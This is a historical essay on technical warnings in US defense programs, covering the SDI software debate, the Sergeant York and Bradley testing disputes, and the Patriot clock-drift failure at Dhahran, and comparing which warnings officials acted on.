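John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence," thought Parnas was wrong about what programmers could do. McCarthy's *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts addressed to Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson, includes suggestions from Robert Jastrow, a physicist who supported SDI. McCarthy wrote that no law of computer science limits the size of a reliable program. He argued that programmers already wrote code for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and could test it in simulations harsher than any real conditions. They could also prove parts of a program correct, and they had years to improve their proof methods while other engineers developed the weapons.

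His best example was AT&T's software for electronic telephone switching. It had about 10 million instructions, the number people expected SDI to need, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, similarly told the senators that the telephone network was more reliable than its parts. Parnas replied that people used the network constantly and that it did not have to work against an enemy trying to make it fail.

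McCarthy was right that Parnas had no theorem to support his prediction. But McCarthy also stressed that nobody yet knew what the software would have to do, which made it as hard to promise success as to predict failure. SDI's defenders disagreed about the role of mathematical verification. McCarthy considered it especially important, while the Eastport panel wanted it for a few critical parts and did not expect it to be sufficient.

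Their better argument was that the defense did not need to be perfect. McCarthy noted that an imperfect system could still deter an attack, and the panel hoped for one good enough that no Soviet planner could be "reasonably assured" of success. Parnas's uncertainty about whether the software would work would also help deter an attack, because Soviet planners could not be sure that it would fail.

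That is a sound argument for a limited defense, but not for the goal Parnas was addressing. If the Soviet Union launched 5,000 warheads and the defense stopped 90 percent, 500 would still land. The United States would continue to rely on the threat of retaliation, and Soviet leaders who thought the defense might work could offset it by building more missiles.

The two sides met at MIT that fall in a debate among four prominent computer scientists. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had opposed the ABM in 1969, argued against Seitz and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman. Jon Jacky, who reported on the debate for a newsletter, recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the national press, including the New York Times, covered it.

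The argument continued after SDI ended. Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, blamed errors on customers' unwillingness to pay for better programs. He wrote that software never wears out and always responds to the same input in the same way, so a government willing to spend enough could have virtually perfect programs. This answers Parnas's complaints about how the industry worked but not his point about the enemy, since a program that mistakes a new kind of decoy for a warhead will make that mistake every time. Halpern partly avoided the problem by assuming a small attack from a country that might have no decoys.

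### Press and Congress

Parnas's clearest effect was on public debate. Jacky's Atlantic article of June 1985, which he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain SDI's software problem, appeared before Parnas resigned. But Jacky was an outside critic, while Parnas was the first scientist known to have quit an SDIO panel. Newspapers across the country printed excerpts from Parnas's essays, and two scientific journals published them in full.

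Parnas testified on December 3, 1985. Later that month Congress ordered its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised it on science, to study whether SDI was feasible, and in the accompanying report legislators told the office to examine the software. Parnas probably had some influence on that instruction. The ABM debate of 1969 had not prompted a similar order, but the computer experts of the 1980s had the professional standing that Slayton thinks their predecessors lacked, and Parnas had just resigned publicly.

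The Office of Technology Assessment put Parnas, Seitz and Garwin on its advisory panel, along with Victor Vyssotsky, who had worked on Safeguard at Bell Laboratories. The office delivered a classified report in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what the public could see. The public version, *SDI* (1988), came out in May without its last three chapters, which dealt with enemy countermeasures and attacks on the system. Its authors complained that the censorship stifled debate without denying adversaries anything they did not already have.

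The chapter on software survived. A month before publication, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* relayed a Washington Post report that the office had found the defense would probably suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time the country used it, and that programmers probably could not write the necessary instructions in the foreseeable future. The office's own wording was more cautious, giving a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, which can be well below one half. Its main reason was the same as Parnas's, that nobody could test the software realistically.

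In *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, faulted critics for imagining a single program in one command center. It argued, as the Eastport panel had, that many small computers in orbit and on the ground could share the work.

### Architecture, budget and goal

SDIO accepted the panel's diagnosis. In a February 1986 memorandum, it agreed that battle management might be "the long pole in the tent", the part that would take longest to get right. In 1990 it adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. The design resembled what the panel had recommended, but small interceptors were also cheaper and harder for an enemy to destroy.

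Parnas's part in this change is uncertain, and the documents do not show that he caused it. The panel had its assignment before he resigned, and an earlier government study had advised against adding the software last. The panel thanked him for his help but gave particular thanks to Vyssotsky. Parnas made it harder for SDIO to treat the software as a minor item, and he may have strengthened the position of panel members who wanted a simpler design.

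Legislators also gave SDI less money than the administration wanted. For fiscal year 1987 they cut a request of $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, although Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had assured them in the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986) that the amount was not overly ambitious. For 1988 the administration asked for $5.4 billion and was likely to get $3.9 billion or less, according to The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. Spending could still grow despite these cuts of more than a quarter. The program received about $7.4 billion from 1984 through 1987, according to GAO's fact sheet *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

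The Scientist attributed the cuts to SDI's declining technical credibility and to anger over the administration's new interpretation of the 1972 ABM treaty. The software dispute and doubts about the weapons both contributed to the loss of credibility, but nobody has determined how much was due to the software dispute.

The program's goal had begun to change before Parnas resigned in June 1985. That January, a White House pamphlet described SDI as research on technologies that might strengthen deterrence, a much smaller ambition than making nuclear weapons obsolete. By 1988 SDIO was planning three phases. The first would only make Soviet planners less confident of the outcome of an attack, the second would protect many military targets, and the third would eliminate the missile threat. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the first phase might stop anywhere from a few warheads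 to a modest fraction of them.

Criticism of the software, the state of the weapons, and the cost all gave SDIO reasons to stress the smaller goal. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to defense against limited strikes. In May 1993 President Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, closed SDIO and gave its successor agency the main task of stopping shorter-range missiles. SDIO never deployed the national defense that Reagan asked for, so nobody learned whether its software would have worked.

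### The physicists and the beam weapons

Many of Reagan's supporters expected lasers and particle beams to do much of the shooting. In 1983 the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, decided to examine these weapons. The Nobel laureate Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study. Its members included scientists from the Air Force, Sandia and other laboratories that worked for the military, so the group, like Parnas, was hard to dismiss as hostile to weapons.

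The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (1987) compared the performance of existing beams with what a defense would need. Chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts and needed to become at least 100 times as powerful, which implies 20 megawatts or more. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet pulses, had reached about 10 kilojoules per pulse, and a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, or 10,000 times as much. The report estimated that, even in the best circumstances, an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research.

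Supporters of SDI disputed these figures. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a 70-page critique within weeks, and in November he debated the study's leaders in *Debate on APS Directed‐Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). They disagreed about whether the physicists had been too pessimistic, and more experiments could settle much of that question. Parnas had no comparable number for software. A laser that is 100 times too weak may improve by a factor of 10 in a few years, but there was no scale for measuring progress toward software that people could trust.

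The physicists identified software reliability as an important problem but left it aside, as Garwin had in the 1960s.

The physicists' study hurt the program's standing in Congress, according to The Scientist, but its effect on the choice of weapons is harder to see. SDIO planned to use rockets that destroyed missiles by colliding with them in its first phase. In 1985, more than a year before the physicists reported, the Eastport Study Group had already considered such weapons the most practical for early use.

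### Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of nuclear design at the Livermore laboratory from 1980 and of defense systems from February 1984, warned about one of the beam weapons, an X-ray laser that the laboratory was developing. The laser would use a nuclear explosion to power its beams in the instant before the blast destroyed it. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, promoted the idea to Reagan's officials.

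In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter telling Keyworth that many physics questions remained and that nobody had established a military use for the device. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, and Woodruff did not. Batzel thought Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller was a "technical optimist".

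A year later Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly in theory. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze that described the chance of ever building such a weapon as "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it, because it also discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Department of Energy.

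Woodruff briefed Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He did not get to present his views to McFarlane or to CIA director William Casey, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed on the laser. In October 1985 Woodruff resigned as associate director. In 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him.

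Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate. Its June 1988 report, also titled *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), disappointed Woodruff. It showed that the laboratory's official statements, some of them his own, had often resembled the claims he disputed. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff had sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum describing two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", which was at least as strong as Teller's phrase. Scientists who knew the project disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate.

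But GAO had only compared the two sides' claims. It did not determine which were correct or search the official files for anything like Teller's claim about the desk-sized device. Batzel himself told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported that claim. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, agreed with Woodruff that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and said it still was not. Woodruff's claims about the weapon's prospects were therefore better supported than his claims about the test results. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), Representative Pete Stark called the report biased and demanded that GAO retract it, but the agency refused.

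Parnas could publish because his argument rested on general knowledge of software. Woodruff's evidence was classified, so he could not publish the unsent letters, and officials heard his objections only when he could get a meeting. The Department of Energy asked two former laboratory directors to investigate. One of them, John Foster, reported that the officials who had received Teller's and Wood's presentations did not feel misled. This is weak evidence, because people who believe an exaggerated claim would not feel misled by it. The other, George Dacey of Sandia, concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority, but that the record would have been more complete if it had included more of Woodruff's views in writing.

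## Independent field tests and the Patriot failure, 1983–1991

Roy Woodruff could raise his doubts about the X-ray laser with officials only when his director approved a letter or somebody agreed to meet him. In September 1983, three months before Teller's first letter about the laser, Congress created a Pentagon office that could report on new weapons without permission from the people building them.

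### Why Congress wanted independent tests

Development tests measure whether a weapon meets the specifications in its contract. In operational tests, its ordinary users try it under conditions close to combat. In the early 1980s the armed services ran both kinds of test on weapons they already wanted to buy. Senator William Roth told a hearing on June 23, 1983, that a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own", according to Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). The contractor wants to start production, and the officers and civilians behind the project have reputations at stake. Roth thought their urgency was useful as long as someone independent checked the weapon. A congressional staffer quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* compared the Defense Department to students who write and grade their own exams.

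Congress could not easily check the grades. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony from the same month, criticized the Pentagon's data sheets for legislators because they still left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses.

Pentagon leaders and the defense industry strongly objected to an independent testing office, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, but Congress created one in a law of September 24, 1983. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, the President appoints the director from civilian life, without regard to party, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.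 "Suitable" means, among other things, that troops can keep the weapon working in the field.

The director cannot cancel a weapon, but the Secretary can no longer approve one without Congress knowing the director's assessment. The Stimson Center counts many later attempts to weaken or abolish the office, and the Pentagon has recently cut the office's staff.

### The Sergeant York

One of the office's early cases was the Sergeant York, or DIVAD, which the Army had already started to produce. It was a pair of radar-aimed 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis, meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion.

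Army managers wanted the Sergeant York gun in service within six and a half years of the program's start in 1977. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that managers told contractors to use proven parts, let very few officials watch the work, and put off much of the testing until production had begun. The contract fixed the prices of three yearly orders, and the Army could place each order on a set date whether or not the gun had worked.

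GAO's auditors warned about this plan several times. In January 1980 they recommended developing both competing prototypes further before choosing a winner. The Pentagon replied that the Army's engineers expected both to be about equally durable. The Army picked Ford Aerospace in May 1981, and a check test that winter did not show that the company had fixed all the faults. Army testers then abandoned a seven-month reliability test because they judged the prototype unfit for it. In January 1983 GAO urged the Army to confirm that the gun was reliable before placing the next order. Officials answered such warnings that the risks did not justify a delay and that staying on schedule would save money. By the end of fiscal year 1983 the Army had ordered 146 guns.

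Congress knew little of this. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told senators that in one test the gun fired about 3,600 of a planned 15,000 rounds and traveled less than 300 of a planned 4,000 miles. The data sheet sent to Congress noted only that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned.

In 1984 the Pentagon's research chief held up the third order until the Army ran realistic tests. A five-day trial of three guns that summer was inconclusive, so Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put off the decision until after larger tests in 1985. According to Time, Congress would release more money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications.

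The gun did fairly well against its contract specifications, meeting or exceeding 141 of the 163 tested, although Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 it missed particularly significant. It averaged an estimated 21 hours between failures instead of the required 37. Assuming a constant failure rate, it would run for 24 hours without a failure about 32 percent of the time (e^(−24/21)), compared with 52 percent at the required rate.

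The operational test consisted of 51 valid half-hour trials. Soldiers defended a force against simulated air attack, sometimes with the Sergeant York and sometimes with the Vulcan, the older gun it was to replace. The Army had decided beforehand that the Sergeant York would pass if the force's losses to air attack were 27 to 36 percent lower than with the Vulcan.

Army evaluators then disagreed with one another:

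- The center that ran the trials thought 51 were too few and too varied. It relied mainly on more than 1,200 separate opportunities to engage aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective. (Opportunities within one trial share the same crews, ground and weather, so they are weaker evidence than 1,200 independent tests.)
- The Army's operational test agency dropped trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat. It concluded that the gun had met the standard for losses, but also found that it was ready for use at most 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent. Counting time spent waiting for parts and paperwork, the figure would have been 33 percent.
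- A final Army assessment on August 22, 1985, called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention the weaknesses of the standard.

The Pentagon later denied that these were separate verdicts and said the final assessment drew on more and better data.

The new test office reviewed the same trials and found only a marginal improvement. Time reported that its director, Jack Krings, called the gun "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat". The test let pilots playing Soviet crews hover up to six kilometers from their targets, beyond the gun's reach. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the Army had argued that Soviet pilots could not hit anything from that distance in a real battle, especially in Europe, with its hills and low cloud. Pentagon officials overruled the Army because they thought six kilometers represented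 the current threat.

The Army's objection was reasonable, because the result depended partly on a guess about Soviet pilots. But the gun's breakdowns were enough to make it unsuitable whether or not that guess was right.

Weinberger accepted the test office's evaluation over the Army's and canceled the program on August 27, after 64 guns had been delivered. Five days earlier, senior Army officials had told him in classified meetings that an abrupt stop would be unwise and uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). The independent evaluation clearly influenced the decision, but it came after the money for 146 guns had been committed. The Army had decided to produce the Sergeant York before the 1983 law took effect, and GAO noted that the law still allowed a weapon to enter limited production before anyone had shown that it worked.

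Ford Aerospace had also given an unusually broad warranty that covered design errors, but it guaranteed only that the gun would meet its specifications in a controlled test. A gun can meet nearly all of its specifications and still fail to protect troops.

### Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley Fighting Vehicle carries an infantry squad into battle alongside tanks. The dispute over it was about what would happen to the squad when an enemy weapon hit the vehicle.

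In 1983 the Pentagon's director of testing proposed firing live munitions at American aircraft, vehicles and ships loaded as they would be in combat. The Marine Corps recommended against it, and the Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs wanted further study, partly because they thought computer simulation had been generally successful. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), the services agreed only after the Pentagon excluded ships and let existing technical groups run the tests. Neither the services nor any other organization had to supply the targets.

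Air Force Colonel James Burton oversaw this program for the Secretary's office. He wanted "full-up" tests, in which the target carries its fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid, because fires and explosions do much of the damage. The Army's armor specialists preferred to shoot mostly at inert vehicles and separate parts and to calculate the rest with computer models. Those models still used data from Canadian trials in 1959, the last comprehensive live-fire series against armored vehicles.

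Burton approved the aircraft testers' plan, which included fuel and ammunition from the start, and repeatedly objected to the armor testers' plan, which mostly left them out. The head of the armor program complained that Burton dictated to him almost daily. With the Pentagon's consent, the Army then withdrew the Bradley from the joint program, saying it could test the vehicle sooner and on a larger scale.

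The Army fired its first series of shots at the Bradley in 1985, and the Pentagon reported the results to Congress that December. Burton's account was much more critical. He found that most antitank weapons did considerable damage and that the ammunition stored aboard would be a major hazard to the crew. He said the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that he told Congress the testers had picked the exact spots to hit and used rail-guided weapons. Burton measured vulnerability by casualties per shot, while the official report gave no expected casualties.

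GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) largely supported him. It concluded that the test conditions had made the vehicle look less vulnerable and that the results did not realistically represent combat casualties. GAO also wanted the Pentagon to combine the test shots with the Army's computer models, because the shots alone were not enough for a full assessment.

The choice of aiming points matters a great deal when there are few shots. Suppose fuel and ammunition lie behind a quarter of the vehicle's side. If ten shots land at random, the chance that at least one hits that quarter is about 94 percent (1 − 0.75^10). If testers aim all ten elsewhere, none will hit it, however dangerous it is. But an engineer who wants to know whether a new armor plate holds has to aim at it, because each vehicle can take only a few shots. GAO thought the two sides could not agree on how to choose shots until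 they had decided what the tests were for.

The Army replied that the Bradley did everything its designers intended, that nobody had ever meant it to stop antitank rounds, and that unqualified critics had misread the data. It expected the vehicle's speed, guns and tactics to keep it from being hit. Vulnerability analysts multiply three probabilities:

chance of destruction = chance that an enemy engages the vehicle × chance that he then hits it × chance that the hit destroys it

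In an example in GAO's report, the risk is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14. Crews who hid well enough to halve the first number would reduce the risk to 0.07, as would engineers who halved the third. Live-fire tests measure only the third number, so a bad result does not prove that the vehicle will do badly in battle. The Army therefore had a sound argument in principle, but no evidence that its tactics worked. In another report, *Bradley Vehicle* (November 1986), GAO called the Bradley's ability to carry squads safely questionable because the Army had not shown that the vehicle could use cover and concealment effectively.

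By then the Army's Chief of Staff had suspended the second series of shots, which had begun in March 1986. Burton had questioned how the Army was running the tests, and the Army asked two panels of outside experts for advice on the method. Firing resumed in October.

Congress required live-fire tests by law that fall. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1987, a major new combat vehicle or aircraft cannot go beyond low-rate production until testers have fired likely enemy munitions at one loaded with all the flammables and explosives it would carry in combat. The tests must give priority to the risk of casualties and come early enough for designers to correct what they find. The Secretary of Defense may waive them only by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. A separate section ordered live-fire and operational tests of the Bradley,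 including a comparison between the Army's improved version and a "minimum casualty vehicle" that the Secretary's office had encouraged.

By December 1987 the test results had also led the Army to decide to move the ammunition inside the vehicle, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). The Army planned to fit about 600 vehicles, and eventually 4,500 of some 6,800, with reactive armor, explosive tiles that disrupt an incoming warhead's jet. The changes would raise the vehicle's weight to 65,000 pounds.

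A National Research Council committee later reviewed the methods in dispute, and its 1989 conclusions appear in the National Academies' *Board on Army Science and Technology Review of the Army's Assessment Methodology*. The committee found that combat-loaded tests had helped reduce vulnerability, although more careful engineering tests could have found many of the same problems earlier and more cheaply. It agreed with the Army that so few shots could not produce statistically significant estimates and that only computer models could cover every weapon, angle and range. But it judged that suitable models did not exist, mainly because the Army had done too little experimental firing. Burton's method was expensive, but in 1985 the cheaper tests the committee preferred were not providing the same information.

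With backing from members of Congress, Burton's warning led to a safer vehicle and a lasting law, but in March 1987 Senator David Pryor and Representative Mel Levine said the Air Force had forced him to retire because he criticized the tests. The Pentagon's inspector general had cleared the Air Force of impropriety in a report that they called "incomplete and misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

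### The Patriot's clock

The Army had designed the Patriot missile battery for Europe, where it would shoot at aircraft flying up to twice the speed of sound and move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, commanders used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. The batteries usually stayed in one place. On February 25, 1991, a Scud struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98. The battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired at the missile.

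When a Patriot's radar first detected an object, the computer predicted where a Scud would be at the next detection. It then looked only inside a small window, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time, so an error in the time moved the window.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary digits cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimal digits cannot express one third. As Kaw shows in *Round off errors and the Patriot missile*, the computer's 24-bit registers held 209,715/2,097,152. The exact value is 209,715.2/2,097,152, so each tick came out short by

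0.2 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, and the error had by then grown to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives the effect on the window:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
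| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO cites elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters. At either speed, the shift would be more than four times the 137 meters at which the battery lost its target.

The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, so a slightly slow clock would have caused only a tiny error if both readings had been short by the same fraction. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the errors did not cancel. The software had a subroutine that converted the time more accurately, but programmers had not inserted it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer could therefore subtract an uncorrected time from a corrected one, which made the result too long by the whole error accumulated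 since the battery was switched on. The battery would have tracked better if the programmers had left the old conversion everywhere.

### A warning without a number

The evidence came from Israel, which also used Patriots. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their batteries for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders used them, and on February 11 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data showing that the window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The officials there knew that a battery could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The error grows in proportion to time, at 2.5 percentage points an hour, so the limit was

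50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 hours.

Nobody in the project office did this calculation. The officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. But they corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they sent users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and that a software change was coming. They did not specify how long that was, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

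The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours by the evening of February 25, so its crew must have last restarted it around the day of the message. It passed the 20-hour limit around February 22. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

*Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press account in The Seattle Times that August, differs from GAO's account on two points. It reports that the Army sent no alert bulletins to operators, whereas GAO describes the message of February 21. It also reports that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on February 24, which fits GAO's date if the tape took two more days to reach Dhahran. Internal Army papers included in the article show that the technicians considered the fault less important than other improvements. According to a program office report, they attached no significance to the change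 "because no prior related tracking problems had been seen".

A useful message needed only to tell crews to restart the computer at least every eight hours, and that after 20 hours without a restart it would not track a Scud. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes, or about 0.3 percent of a battery's time. Installing the new software would have taken at least one to two hours.

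The message to crews described the fault correctly but left them to decide whether it applied to them. They could not, because only the project office had the Israeli figures and the 50 percent limit. The promise of new software may also have led crews to think they only needed to wait. Two weeks before the attack, the engineers had the information for an exact warning and needed to do only one division to produce it.

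Even a precise warning might not have saved the soldiers, because crews might have ignored it, and Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Restarting the computer would still have given the battery a chance to fire. The Army's only public statement on the investigation, in June 1991, did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the failure.

After the war the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other faults. A prewar test that ran a battery for a day and then sent it a simulated Scud could have exposed this one. But a realistic operational test would have copied the mission the Army expected, in which the crew would have moved the battery after a few hours.

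## What the influential warnings had in common

Good evidence alone does not explain which warnings officials acted on. The Army used recorded data to warn Patriot crews in February 1991 and promised a repair, but the warning did not help the battery at Dhahran. The two laboratory directors who met President Carter in 1978 offered him little more than their professional judgment, and that July he cut the proposed test ban from five years to three.

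The table compares 17 warnings. Times run from each warning to the decision that dealt with it, and the four outcomes are defined at the start of this history.

| Warning | Position | Channel | Evidence | Remedy | Sponsor | Time to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science advisers on Nike-Zeus, late 1950s | White House advisers | Private advice | Physics calculations | Keep it in development | Eisenhower, Kennedy | Under 4 years | Adopted |
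| Agnew on NATO weapons, 1960 | Weapons physicist | Closed hearing | Working lock | Coded locks | Joint Committee, Wiesner | 1½ years | Adopted |
| Rubel on Minuteman, 1960 | Senior Pentagon civilian | Memorandum | Analysis of launch circuits | New launch controls | McNamara | About 1 year | Adopted |
| Bethe, Garwin and York on the ABM, 1968 | Current and former advisers | Article, testimony | Physics calculations | Don't deploy | Half the Senate | 1½ years | Rejected |
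| McCracken on ABM software, 1969 | Textbook writer | Magazine letter, petition | Analogy | Don't deploy | None | 1 month | Rejected |
| Shay on Polaris, about 1970 | Atomic Energy Commission official | Safety review | Analysis of launch circuits | Stronger fix | Walske | Unknown | Adopted |
| Sandia on new weapons, 1970 | Weapon engineers | Briefings, release approvals | Charred parts | New safety switches | None needed | 7 years to production | Adopted |
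| Fowler on old weapons, 1974 | Sandia vice president | Letter, briefings | Charred parts | Repair or retire | Glenn, Watkins | 16 years | In form only until 1990 |
| John Bradley on the command network, 1977 | Agency engineer | Letter to White House staff | Exercise results | Fix the network | None | Under 3 months | Rejected |
| Agnew and Batzel on the test ban, 1978 | Laboratory directors | Meeting with the President | Judgment | Keep testing | Schlesinger | Weeks | Adopted in part |
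| GAO on NORAD's computers, 1978 | Auditors | Public report | Audit | Replace them | None before the alerts | 3 years | After an accident |
| NORAD staff on software testing, 1970s | Users | Budget request | Reasoning | Separate test computer | None | 2 months after the alert | After an accident |
| GAO, then the test office, on the Sergeant York, 1980 | Auditors, testers | Reports | Field trials | Test before buying | Weinberger | 5½ years | Adopted |
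| Woodruff on the X-ray laser, 1983 | Laboratory manager | Unsent letters, one briefing | Classified data | Correct the claims | None | No decision | Rejected |
| Parnas on SDI software, 1985 | Panel member | Resignation, essays | Argument from experience | None | Congress, for a study | 6 months | In form only |
| Burton on the Bradley vehicle, 1985 | Colonel on the Secretary's staff | Objections, testimony | Test shots | Realistic tests | Members of Congress | About 1 year | Adopted |
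| Patriot office on clock drift, 1991 | Program engineers | Message to crews | Recorded data | New software | None | 2 weeks | After an accident |

Some entries are debatable, especially two. The 1972 treaty partly reversed the ABM physicists' defeat, and whether the laboratory directors influenced Carter depends on the date of their meeting.

### Showing the failure

Harold Agnew showed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a working lock for nuclear weapons, and Kennedy ordered locks a year and a half later. Fred Iklé had proposed locks two years before Agnew, but he had only an argument to offer, and the services opposed them. The contrast suggests that a demonstration helped persuade officials, but the science advisers prevailed without one in the dispute over Nike-Zeus. They had only calculations about decoys, while the Army had a successful interception to show.

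Sandia's burned circuit boards were as vivid as any evidence in the table, but years of briefings did not get most of the old weapons repaired. Agnew had demonstrated a remedy, while the boards showed only a danger, and an official could accept the evidence and still doubt that a bomber would ever burn in that way. The boards also implied that somebody had been careless. According to the National Security Archive, Donald Cotter and other defense officials took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Sandia had already given offense in this way when its managers described its environmental sensors to the military as "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

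Fowler's letter was drier. Sandia Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* includes what appears to be a copy. For each weapon, the copy lists the safety requirement in force when the weapon entered the stockpile, describes how its safety system works, and judges whether that system is adequate. Weapon specialists could check these claims, and the armed services' own specialists agreed with the letter's main point within two years.

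Demonstrations probably matter most to people who cannot check the reasoning, such as legislators. Eisenhower's physicists did not need them to persuade other physicists, which fits Slayton's thesis about shared rules of calculation. But someone warning of a rare failure often has nothing to demonstrate. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers.

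### Repairs and verdicts

Officials can approve a repair without admitting that the whole program was a mistake. Stevens, the Sandia safety manager, formally dissented from the Army's plans for the Pershing II missile in Europe. Its launch exercises ran the countdown to one second before takeoff, and he feared that somebody could use this to launch a missile without authorization. John Wagner, an Army captain who had worked with Sandia, found a way to keep the missile and remove the danger by fitting its first stage with a safety device that only a coded signal could release.

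Parnas offered nothing of this kind. He asked officials to accept that a program the President had announced on television could not succeed, and Congress responded by ordering a study. McCracken's verdict on the ABM software did not lead even to a study.

Yet officials did accept verdicts against Nike-Zeus and the Sergeant York. The advisers on Zeus left the Army a development program, which supports Wilson's argument that such advisers opposed particular weapons but protected research. Defense Secretary Weinberger could cancel the Sergeant York without leaving the troops worse off because they still had the older gun, which had done nearly as well in the tests.

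A warning that proposes a specific repair may also fail if the repair is expensive. The locks for NATO weapons cost $23.4 million. Repairing the Air Force's two most widely used bombs would have cost $360 million, several times as much even after adjusting for inflation, and the Air Force would have had to take bombs off alert to do it. Restarting a Patriot cost almost nothing, but the engineers never told the crews how often to do it.

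### Sponsors and retaliation

Seven of the eight warnings officials adopted had a sponsor, compared with one of the four they rejected. This is partly true by definition, because a warning with a sponsor has already gained some official support. A more useful question is what kind of official became a sponsor.

Senator Glenn and Energy Secretary Watkins had played no part in the decisions that Sandia criticized. Defense Secretary McNamara had likewise played no part in Minuteman's design when he questioned it in 1961. He was at the top of John Rubel's chain of command, so a sponsor can come from within the critic's chain of command. It seems to be enough that the sponsor has authority over the system and did not approve the fault. Weinberger is an exception, because the Army had ordered most of its Sergeant York guns while he was Secretary.

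Robert Peurifoy did not need a sponsor to get the safety system into Sandia's new weapons, because he could refuse to sign their release without it. The physicists who warned against the ABM system lost even though half the Senate supported them.

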